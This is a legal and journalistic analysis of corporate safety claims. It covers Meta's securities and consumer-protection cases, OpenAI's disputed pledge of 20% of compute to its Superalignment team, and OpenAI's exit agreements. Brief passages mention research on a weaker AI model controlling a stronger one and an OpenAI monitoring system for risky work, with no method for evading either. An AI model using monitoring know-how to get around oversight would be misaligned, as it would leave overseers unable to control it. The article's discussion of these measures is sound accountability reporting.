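Facebook agreed to pay $100 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The judgment barred it from violating several rules on company reporting and Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, which a company can violate through negligence alone. The SEC also alleged that Facebook, when preparing its public filings, had no specific procedure for assessing what its investigation had found. Such a failure could explain the misleading sentence even if the people who drafted it were honest.

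Investors sued over the same warnings under Rule 10b-5, which does require scienter. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let that claim go forward, and Facebook asked the Supreme Court to reverse that ruling. According to the law firm Dorsey (2024), the question was whether a risk disclosure is misleading if it omits that the risk has already materialised, even if the past event poses no known threat to the business.

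The Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief supporting Facebook, argued in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) that the Ninth Circuit's rule would make companies disclose immaterial past incidents and bury the information investors need. That concern is reasonable for a company that suffers small security breaches every week. But Justice Elena Kagan told Facebook's lawyer at the hearing that the inquiry was "more contextual than your position allows for", as quoted in Labaton's *The Supreme Court Dismisses Facebook's Writ of Certiorari*. On her view, the same warning could be misleading if the company knew of a very large breach but need not be if it knew only of trivial ones.

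The justices never settled the point, so there is still no national rule. They heard argument on 6 November 2024 and dismissed the case 16 days later in a one-sentence order, published as *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), saying they should not have agreed to hear it. The law firm BCLP explained in *U.S. Supreme Court Changes Its Mind, Will Not Decide Facebook Dispute* (2024) that this left the Ninth Circuit's decision standing. In that court's territory, a company may therefore face a fraud claim if it warns that something could happen when it already has.

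The investors' suit then went back to the trial court, which had to consider the executives' intent, among other things. In February 2026, Judge Edward Davila let part of it continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Stuck With Part of Investors' Cambridge Analytica Lawsuit* (2026). In August, the investors asked him to certify a class of everyone who bought the stock between February 2017 and July 2018, MLex reported in *Investors seek class certification in US Facebook securities litigation* (2026). The SEC had obtained its settlement 16 months after Facebook's disclosure, but the investors had still not had a trial after more than eight years.

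### No public SEC action on Haugen's complaints

As of October 2026, there is no public record of the SEC bringing an enforcement action on Haugen's complaints, though this does not show that the agency found them weak. Federal law generally gives the SEC five years from a violation to seek civil penalties. The September 2021 complaints concerned statements Facebook had already made, so that deadline has probably passed unless the company agreed to extend it. However, the SEC has up to ten years to recover profits from intentional fraud.

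Haugen's lawyer had cited protection against retaliation as a reason to file, but a later case suggests that this protection can depend on how well the insider's concern fits securities law. Attaullah Baig, a cybersecurity official at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, alleged that Meta fired him soon after he told Zuckerberg that he had gone to the SEC. In March 2026 a magistrate judge dismissed his retaliation claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, without prejudice, so he could try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), he had not sufficiently alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's disclosure rules, or set out facts on the elements of securities fraud. The ruling did not decide whether his security concerns were correct.

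### The Ohio pension fund's suit

The most detailed test of the theory behind Haugen's complaints was an investor lawsuit. Ohio's attorney general filed it in late 2021 on behalf of the Ohio Public Employees Retirement System, which held Meta shares, and the complaint drew largely on Haugen's information, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Securities Fraud Suit Over Statements About Content, Teen Safety*. The suit covers people who bought Meta stock between 27 April and 21 October 2021.

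Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to fraud. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reviewed 60 statements and let the claims over 14 of them proceed.

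| Subject | Statements challenged | Statements that survived | Main reasons the others failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-check | 16 | 2 | The investors did not say who wrote or received the internal documents |
| Ranking and content moderation | 23 | 0 | The documents lacked the same details, were too old, or did not contradict the statement |
| Instagram and young users | 17 | 12 | The statement was an opinion, or the research concerned a different group or product |
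| Duplicate accounts | 4 | 0 | A small sample of new accounts did not contradict figures for all users |

Few of the 46 dismissals rested on opinion or puffery. The judge treated as puffery Meta's statements that it was taking "significant steps" against misinformation and that it did more than anyone else in the industry to keep bad content out. She rejected the challenge to Zuckerberg's description of the 2018 ranking change as a success because it was an opinion and the investors had not alleged that he disbelieved it. Meta had raised these defences against many more statements, but she refused to apply them to statements that someone could check, such as its claim that it removed content that broke its rules.

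The investors had much more trouble with the internal documents, because they had mostly quoted them from The Wall Street Journal's articles and could not say who had written a report, who had received it or what data it used. On cross-check, they cited the finding that Facebook was reviewing less than 10 per cent of the content the programme covered. This seems plainly to contradict Facebook's claim to treat everyone alike, but the judge dismissed 14 of the 16 statements, mainly because the investors lacked those details about the documents. The two that remained were claims that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions. For those, the investors also had a public report from October 2021 by the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions. The board had found that the company was not "fully forthcoming" about the programme.

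One of the dismissed statements was an assurance from Meta to the Oversight Board. The judge held that the investors had not shown that Meta made it in a way calculated to influence people who buy shares, and had not said who at Meta made it or when.

On hate speech, the investors relied partly on the March 2021 estimate that Facebook acted on "as little as 3-5%" of it. The judge wanted to know who had drafted the document and whether it covered all of Facebook or one region. She added that even if she considered the estimate, it would not contradict Meta's statements that it was working to reduce hate speech and that hate speech had become less prevalent. She also dismissed the claim over Meta telling shareholders that a proposal on harmful content was "unnecessary", although that statement had looked like one of the investors' more promising examples of a half-truth.

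The allegations about Instagram were the most successful, although several failed because the research did not cover the subject of the statement. Mosseri had said that there was little research on whether social media was good for children under 13. Meta's studies covered teenagers, and the investors had not alleged that Meta had any research on younger children. Mosseri had also said that concerns about Facebook's effect on well-being were probably overblown, but the research in the complaint was about Instagram.

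His remark most open to challenge was that research on teenage girls' mental health had found effects that were "bi-directional" and "quite small". The judge treated this as a statement of fact because he had not prefaced it with "I think" or "I believe", and she found that the internal research made the allegation of falsity plausible. Meta objected that the investors had picked out unfavourable documents. The judge did not assess the small samples of girls who answered the questions about body image and suicide, but a jury can hear about them at trial, so Meta's objection may carry more weight there.

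Some of the 12 Instagram statements survived partly because Meta argued badly. It challenged five of them only in a footnote, and the judge declined to consider arguments made there. On three others, including Meta's claim that it removes content that encourages suicide, she noted that Meta had cited no authority for its position. The survival of 12 of the 17 statements is therefore weaker support for the investors than it appears.

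### Who knew, and whether the truth moved the share price

The investors alleged that all Meta employees had access to its research on teenagers, but access alone did not establish scienter, because an executive may never have opened the reports. The investors also cited a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg without specifying what the research behind it contained. A general motive to protect profits was not enough either, because every company has one.

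The judge inferred that three executives likely knew about the research because they had addressed it so specifically in public. Zuckerberg and Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, had discussed it before Congress, and Karina Newton, Instagram's head of public policy, had disputed the newspaper's reading of it. Mosseri had referred to outside research, so the judge dismissed the claims against him, but his "bi-directional" remark stayed in the case against Meta and the other three. On cross-check, she found a strong inference of scienter against Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, because the complaint described them as personally involved in its decisions.

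To connect the deception to a financial loss, the investors alleged that Meta's shares fell by nearly $13 after disclosures about Instagram on 14 and 28 September 2021, and by a further $16.78 after Haugen's television interview. The judge accepted this as plausible, noting that an immediate fall can help rule out other causes. However, the last fall came on Monday 4 October, when Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were all offline for about six hours. The outage is an obvious alternative explanation, so the investors will probably need expert evidence to separate its effect from that of the interview.

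The judge let the investors amend most of the claims she dismissed. According to *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' law firm, BLB&G, the case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Those documents can supply the authors, dates and recipients that the newspaper articles lacked.

### New Mexico's verdict and the 29-state case

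State attorneys general could avoid much of this by suing under consumer-protection law, and could also challenge the products' design directly. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, alleged that Meta's platforms were a "breeding ground" for predators who targeted children. He also alleged that the company had not told consumers what it knew about addiction and other harms.

New Mexico won its case in March 2026. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reported that the verdict could cost Meta up to $375 million, a total that does not show how much was for deception. Torrez described the verdict as a victory over a company that had misled the public about known risks, and said the state would seek further penalties and court-ordered changes. Meta said it would continue to defend itself "vigorously" and stood by its record on protecting teenagers.

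A larger group of states had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and by 2026 the group numbered 29. The states alleged that Meta had deceived the public about the risks to young users and, separately, that it had acted unfairly by designing and releasing features it knew would harm those users. They also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, in breach of a federal privacy law.

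Meta asked for summary judgment, which a court grants when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the same court denied the request in June 2026 (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She ruled separately on the deception and unfairness claims and sent both to trial.

The states had offered evidence of more than a hundred deceptive statements, but neither side had given the judge a definitive list, and she discussed a few examples. In 2018 Meta told the BBC that "at no stage does wanting something to be addictive factor into" its design process. Mosseri told Congress in 2021 that he did not believe the research suggested the products were addictive, and Davis told Congress that she disagreed with calling them addictive.

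Meta first argued that these statements could not be false because the standard diagnostic manuals don't list social media addiction as a disorder. The judge replied that Meta had denied addictiveness in general terms, without mentioning a diagnosis, and that a jury could reasonably understand the denials to mean that Facebook and Instagram were not built to make teenagers use them compulsively. She pointed to internal documents, including a 2019 presentation that called addiction "common on IG", and to expert witnesses who said that the design did encourage such use. She found a genuine dispute about addiction itself and about whether Meta's denials were false.

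Meta also argued that the court could not attribute the beliefs of some employees to the executives who spoke. The investors' claims against Mosseri had failed for the same reason in 2024. By 2026, the states had been through discovery and could offer evidence about particular people. A 2019 email to Zuckerberg, copied to Mosseri, included statistics on problematic use and referred to growing scientific evidence that Facebook harmed well-being. In another document, an employee called Instagram "a drug" and wrote that Mosseri "freaked out" at a mention of dopamine. Zuckerberg had testified in a pretrial deposition that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. The judge concluded that each of the three speakers, including Davis, may have known enough for a jury to decide the point.

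Several other defences bore on the kinds of statement that Haugen's lawyers had used:

- Meta claimed immunity for what it told Congress, under a doctrine that protects people who petition the government. The judge found evidence that Meta had also spread those statements to the public through messaging campaigns, and held that repeating them to Congress could not immunise them.
- It argued that the First Amendment protected four statements as opinions. One was Zuckerberg's remark that research had found mental-health benefits from using social apps to connect with people. The judge left the jury to decide whether these were commercial speech, which loses protection if it misleads.
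- It called 62 statements puffery. She declined to sort them one by one, because the states had presented them as parts of a single scheme to obscure the risks.

The last ruling differs sharply from the treatment of the Ohio fund. Congress requires investors to specify each misleading statement and explain why it misleads, so Judge Martínez-Olguín went through a numbered list of statements. Judge Gonzalez Rogers needed only one statement that a jury could find deceptive, and she read each in the context of the others. Vague assurances can therefore matter more in a consumer case, where they may add to the impression left by the company's specific denials.

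### The settlement of August 2026

Meta appealed, citing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from much liability for what their users post. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal and refused to stop the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The trial began in Oakland on 18 August. Mosseri had started to testify when the two sides announced a settlement on 26 August, and the judge approved it the same day, as Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) reported. The settlement covers claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

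Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, though a later Associated Press account by Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026) put the maximum at $18 billion. About $5.3 billion of the $17 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safety features and paying the same amount between them, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta must pay the remaining $12 billion or so regardless. Its revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so even the full amount would average less than 1 per cent of that revenue a year.

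Most of the other terms change the products. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift, and a ban on showing like counts on minors' posts. The settlement also forbids Meta to make further false or misleading statements about its safety features. Meta had denied the states' allegations, and the settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide whether Meta had deceived anyone or its designs had harmed children.

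### How the deception and design claims compare

The deception claims had a clear legal advantage over the unfairness claims, which Section 230 had limited to a few features: appearance-altering filters, tools for restricting time on the apps, and Instagram's support for multiple accounts. Meta raised seven grounds against the deception claims at summary judgment, but Section 230 was not one of them.

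They were not much easier to prove, however. When a company says that its product is not addictive, proving the statement false requires evidence that the product is addictive. The states relied on the same experts and many of the same documents for both kinds of claim, so a jury that rejected the experts might have rejected both. A claim avoids this difficulty only if the company's statement concerns something other than harm. Two examples are the Cambridge Analytica warning, which concerned whether an event had happened, and Facebook's statement that it applied its rules to everyone. Davis's denial that Meta built its products to hold people's attention for longer falls between the two kinds of statement, since design plans and company targets could contradict it even if no teenager had been harmed.

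The payment also does not show which kind of claim was stronger. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) said the settlement resolved allegations of addictive design, known harm to young people and intentional deception together. Meta might have paid mainly because it feared one of these allegations, or because it did not want Zuckerberg to testify before a jury.

### Whether these cases discourage internal research

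Almost all of this evidence exists because Meta paid people to study its products. If Meta had never asked teenagers how Instagram affected them, there would have been no slides on the subject for an employee to leak. Some argue that if courts punish companies that investigate their products, other companies will investigate less, and the public will know less about the products.

Companies are liable for misleading statements, not for conducting research. Meta could have published its findings with their limitations, or stopped offering reassurance about mental health. But the Ohio ruling gives executives a reason to be cautious about internal research. Zuckerberg, Davis and Newton remained defendants partly because they had discussed the company's research, while Mosseri, who had referred to outside studies, did not. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client not to commission sensitive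 studies, or at least not to talk about them.

In September 2025, The Washington Post reported that four current and former Meta employees had alleged something similar in the company's virtual-reality division. They had given documents to Congress with help from Whistleblower Aid, which had also represented Haugen. They said Meta tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, within weeks of her disclosures. They also said Meta's lawyers suggested that researchers involve them so that legal privilege would cover the communications, and avoid terms such as "illegal" in their findings. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, said a superior had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality.

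Meta denied suppressing research and said the employees had combined a few examples into a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in the division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It said of the interview that privacy rules required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can approve many studies while its lawyers control how researchers describe the results. The number of approvals doesn't show whether this happened at Meta.

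The court record in the states' case contains some evidence that unflattering research continued after 2021. In a 2023 presentation, Instagram staff reported that 56 per cent of the teenagers they surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media. They called problematic use "prevalent among teens" and found that those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. But this study also served a commercial purpose, because it showed why Meta was losing users. A study of harm that does not affect revenue would be a better test of whether Meta's research had changed.

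The 2026 settlement partly addresses the problem for the features it covers. Meta must give an independent auditor wide access to its information, and the auditor can tell the attorneys general directly whether those features work.

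## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for safety research

Most of the disputed statements at Meta described its products or what it was already doing, but one of the most specific claims against an AI company concerns a promise. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a research team called Superalignment to find ways of making "superintelligence", meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, follow human intentions. Researchers call this problem alignment. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its compute (the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI models). Ten months later it disbanded the team, and people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to that amount.

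OpenAI promised 20% of its compute for safety research, but it left room for argument about the total the percentage applied to, the period it covered and what the compute was for. Without those details, the promise means little, even though a percentage ought to be easier to check than a remark about teenagers' well-being.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) makes the pledge twice. In the opening paragraph, the company announced the team and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for research on aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the post and led the team.

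The words "secured to date" tie the amount to what OpenAI had in July 2023, so chips it bought later do not increase the pledge. But "secured" could include capacity that OpenAI had contracted for and not yet received. The pledge covers four years, until July 2027.

OpenAI did not reserve the compute for its new Superalignment team alone. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute". It wrote that the team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. A reader would reasonably conclude that the compute was for a new problem, not for safety work OpenAI was already doing.

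Some people described the pledge more loosely from the start. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the compute power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it includes future purchases. Leike himself tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The announcement also advertised jobs, and researchers deciding whether to apply had more reason than most readers to care how much compute the team would have.

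### What insiders reported

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week Sutskever's departure became public. As CNN (2024) reported, he wrote on X that he had "reached a breaking point" with OpenAI's leaders over the company's priorities. He said that in recent months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". As the team's co-lead, he would have known what it asked for and what it got. But he gave no figure in these remarks and did not say that OpenAI had broken its pledge, and the team could have struggled for compute even if it received the full share it was promised.

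Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported the accusation in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article for Fortune. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI had never allocated the promised compute. They said the team got far less, through a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request extra "flex" compute between budgets, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned the team down. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

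The refusals count against the innocent explanation that the team might have been too new and too small to use a fifth of the company's chips in its first year. It still had only about 25 people when OpenAI closed it, but if managers were rejecting its requests, lack of demand was not the problem. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

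Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or company equity, and his article cites no budget document. People close to the team could have seen its compute allocation and the replies to its requests. They were less likely to know how much compute other teams were using for related research, or whether executives planned to provide more later.

In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation mainly about the trustworthiness of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a more precise figure. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) names Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz as the reporters. According to a summary by Tech Brew, they found that the team had received only around 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

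According to Tech Brew, the investigation drew on memos that Sutskever compiled and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while working at OpenAI. Amodei's notes cannot be the source of the 1 to 2 per cent figure, because he left to found Anthropic, a rival developer, before OpenAI made the pledge. Sutskever could have known the early allocations, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work after November 2023. Tech Brew did not attribute the figure to anyone in its summary or say what total it is a percentage of.

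### One to two per cent of what?

An invented example shows why the total matters. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of processing a year. On one reading of the pledge, OpenAI owed 20 units in all, or 5 a year for four years. If OpenAI then added enough chips to do 300 units a year, those 5 units would be 1.7 per cent of the total. A team with 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute could then be getting roughly what OpenAI had promised.

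The pledge could also mean a fifth of the 2023 chips for all four years, or 20 units every year. That is 6.7 per cent of a 300-unit fleet, so 1 to 2 per cent would fall far short. Someone who had heard only that OpenAI was giving safety "20% of its compute" would expect 60 of those 300 units.

| Reading of the pledge | Units owed each year when the fleet does 300 | Share of the 100-unit fleet | Share of the 300-unit fleet |
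|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's processing in 2023, spread over four years | 5 | 5% | 1.7% |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, for four years | 20 | 20% | 6.7% |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 60 | 20% | 20% |

The team seems to have had the same difficulty. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had set clear metrics for calculating the 20 per cent. The team did not know whether to expect "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

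The fleets in the table are hypothetical, but OpenAI's actual fleet has grown quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI had around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. A fixed amount of compute therefore becomes a smaller percentage of OpenAI's total each year.

That growth helps OpenAI's case less than it seems to, because the team existed only from July 2023 to May 2024. For 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute to equal 5 units a year, the fleet would have had to average 250 to 500 units over those ten months, at least two and a half times its July 2023 size. Unless OpenAI expanded that fast, or the New Yorker's figure used some other total, the team was behind even on the 5-unit schedule.

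All the sources in Kahn's article confirmed that the team never got anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, so the later growth of the fleet cannot explain the shortfall. But on the 5-unit schedule, the team would have been due only a little over 4 units by the time OpenAI closed it, which is also nowhere near 20. The sources' statement therefore shows that OpenAI fell short on the more generous readings of its promise, but does not prove that it fell short on the least generous one. The refused requests make a shortfall on that reading more likely, but they do not show how large it would have been.

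The detail about old hardware is also hard to interpret. OpenAI had promised a share of the chips it had secured before July 2023, and by 2024 those would have been among its older ones. But older chips are usually slower, so if the 1 to 2 per cent was a share of chips, the team's share of the processing was probably smaller.

OpenAI could also keep the pledge by waiting until the fourth year, when doing so would take a smaller share of its computing power. If its fleet had reached 1,000 units by then, it could provide all 20 units with 2 per cent of that year's processing. So if the pledge was to superintelligence alignment in general, and is read literally, OpenAI cannot definitively break it before July 2027.

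But late delivery would defeat much of the purpose, since OpenAI's stated goal was to solve the core technical problems within those four years. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a laboratory that divides its compute among safety research, customers and research that makes its models more capable. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces later danger, and under the main assumptions it is better to move compute from customers to safety early. The result depends on those assumptions, but the reasoning applies to any research that must be ready before something else arrives.

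### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage was (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024).

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that OpenAI said it would continue to uphold the promise. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had "always intended" the commitment to cover safety work throughout the company and not only the work of one team. He did not say how much compute OpenAI had allocated so far. Altman made the same point on X the next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced.

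The pledge changed a little each time someone restated it.

| Who and when | Amount | Total | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% | Compute "secured to date" | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| The senators, July 2024 | 20% | "its computing resources" | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon, July 2024 | At least 20% | Resources "we had secured" | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
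| Altman, August 2024 | At least 20% | "the computing resources" | "safety efforts across the entire company" | Not stated |

The senators' question was worded more loosely than the 2023 announcement, which made it easier for Kwon to say yes. He was right that the announcement did not limit the compute to one team. But "AI safety" covers much more than superintelligence alignment, including work a company would do anyway to keep a product usable.

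*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work, which adds about 20 per cent to the compute used by whatever it covers. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge and is a different fraction. If the monitored work takes 100 units of compute, the monitoring takes 20 more, or about 17 per cent of the combined total, and OpenAI does not monitor all its work this way. OpenAI could arguably count the monitoring as a safety effort under Altman's broader wording. It would be much harder to count under the 2023 wording, because monitoring today's systems is mostly not research into controlling much smarter ones.

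The purpose of the compute therefore matters at least as much as the amount. If OpenAI promised it to the Superalignment team, it broke the promise when it disbanded the team, whatever the size of its fleet. If OpenAI promised it for safety in general, outsiders could hardly show a breach, because OpenAI decides what counts as safety. The text of the promise best supports a reading between the two, in which any team could use the compute but only for superintelligence alignment.

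On that reading, what happened to the research after May 2024 matters. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work. He also said that only about 16 were left of the about 30 people who had worked on the safety of future, highly capable AI. Fewer researchers would probably use less compute, but headcount is a poor measure of compute use.

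### When a broken promise is a false statement

Unlike a statement of fact, a promise concerns the future, so nobody can check on the day it is made whether it will be kept. US courts therefore generally treat a promise as fraudulent only if, when making it, the speaker did not intend to keep it. The *Omnicare* rule on insincere opinions is similar.

Suppose the helmet company's chief executive promises in January to spend a fifth of the research budget on preventing brain injuries, and by December she has spent nothing. If an email from January shows that she had already given the money to another project, her promise was false when she made it. If sales collapsed in March and she cut the budget, she broke her promise but did not lie. December's spending records would look the same in both cases.

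Kahn's sources agreed that the team was short of compute, but their small disagreement about timing may matter more. Five of them said that the team's problems worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and he soon returned. Sutskever had voted to remove him and never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. That account is consistent with OpenAI having meant its promise in July and later changed its priorities. Another source said the shortages existed from the beginning, which is better evidence that the promise was empty, though OpenAI might also have been slow to rearrange its budget.

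The missing metrics are open to the same two interpretations. A company that seriously intended to hand over a fifth of its compute would normally work out how much that was. But companies also announce plans before settling the details.

Whether the promise was sincere also depends on whose intention counts. Leike and Sutskever wrote the announcement and needed the compute, so they very probably meant what they wrote. The executives who controlled the budget may not have intended to provide it, and nothing they wrote about it at the time has become public.

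Kwon's letter may be a better basis than the original announcement for alleging that OpenAI said one thing and knew another. By the time he sent it, OpenAI had disbanded the team and had a year of budgets to consult. Internal messages from 2023 could contradict his statement about what the company had "always intended" if they show that executives meant the compute for Leike and Sutskever's team. His assurance that the company continued to uphold the commitment would at least be misleading if OpenAI was not tracking the total and had no plan to reach it.

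Even then, it is not obvious which law would apply, since Kwon was writing to senators, not to anyone trading OpenAI's securities. The researchers who joined because of the pledge have a more natural complaint, but it is about their employment.

### The records that would settle it

OpenAI does not appear to have published any record of how it divided its compute among teams. To settle the dispute, an outsider would need:

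- an inventory of the compute that OpenAI counted as "secured" on 5 July 2023, with the unit it used
- quarterly budgets and usage logs since then, by project and type of chip
- the Superalignment team's requests for extra compute, and the reasons managers gave for refusing them
- drafts of the announcement, messages approving the 20 per cent, and any schedule for delivering it
- the definition of safety work that OpenAI used in its count, and the date it adopted that definition

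The budgets and logs would show how much compute OpenAI delivered, but only documents from around July 2023, when it made the promise, could show whether it meant to keep it. It also matters when OpenAI defined which work counts toward the 20%, because a company that is short of its target can reach it by counting more kinds of work.

Outside assessors may not see these records. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations to examine its safety work from inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's description of their access. The description mentions items such as source code, training data and technical documentation, but not compute budgets. The first assessments concern the behaviour of models and the safeguards around them.

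A developer can at least roughly estimate how much of its compute goes to safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This was the company's own estimate for a single week, and Anthropic had not promised to reach any particular share. The figure cannot be compared directly with the New Yorker's 1 to 2 per cent, because research and development is only part of what a developer uses compute for. If research and development used half of Anthropic's compute, the 6 per cent would be 3 per cent of the total.

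OpenAI's pledge seems to be the only measurable promise of this kind that insiders at an AI developer have publicly disputed. That may be weak evidence about how other developers treat safety research, since a company that never names a figure can't be accused of missing it. Some reformers would not let companies choose how much compute safety research gets. Gan cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for minimum shares of compute for customers and for "transparent safety research". Such a rule would have to define in advance the total compute from which the shares are taken, the schedule and what counts as "safety research", and give someone outside the company access to the usage logs.

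## OpenAI's exit agreements and what its leaders said they knew

The records that would settle the argument over compute are all inside OpenAI. Another dispute began in May 2024, the week Leike and Sutskever left, over agreements that OpenAI had sent to departing employees to sign. Within days, its leaders conceded that the terms existed and were wrong. Altman said he had not known about them, and nobody has yet proved whether he was telling the truth.

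### Six days in May 2024

Equity often makes up most of what an OpenAI employee expects to earn. Employees receive it in stages, and once a portion has "vested" they normally assume they can keep it if they leave.

On 17 May, Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported for Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars. After the article appeared, a spokesperson told Piper that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

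Altman responded on X the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that OpenAI had never taken any back. He acknowledged that its exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", apologised for it, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to staff that later leaked, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier.

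On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published some of the documents, with the signatures of four executives.

| Document | Who signed it | Relevant terms |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Strict secrecy, in return for equity the employee had already earned |
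| Incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, 10 April 2023 | Altman | Vested units would vanish without a release; OpenAI could also cancel the units of anyone it dismissed, and choose who could sell |

Vox also had emails that showed how OpenAI used these terms. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative told the employee that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Another refused to sign and found a lawyer, and OpenAI then warned him that he would be shut out of future tender offers. These are organised sales in which employees of a private company can sell their shares, and equity is worth little to an employee who can never sell it.

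That evening OpenAI apologised again, more fully. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, unless the promise not to criticise was mutual.

### What Altman's signature proves

Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know". They may, but the inference needs some care.

Altman's short public statement and the incorporation documents, which were 13 months older, cover nearly the same subject. He was apologising for a provision in OpenAI's exit papers, and the incorporation documents he had signed for a holding company contained the same threat to cancel vested equity. His apology also extended to "any documents or communication". The link to the lifelong ban on criticism is weaker, because the clauses Vox described in the incorporation documents required a "general release", which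 is ordinarily a promise not to sue. Someone who had read every page Altman signed would have learned that departing employees could lose their equity, but not necessarily that they had to give up criticising OpenAI to keep it. The difference clearly mattered to current and former staff, who were deciding whether to trust his assurance about their money.

Altman's statement was about his own knowledge, so it was false only if he did know. In most of the disputes at Meta, by contrast, a complainant had to show that a statement was false and, separately, that the speaker knew it was false.

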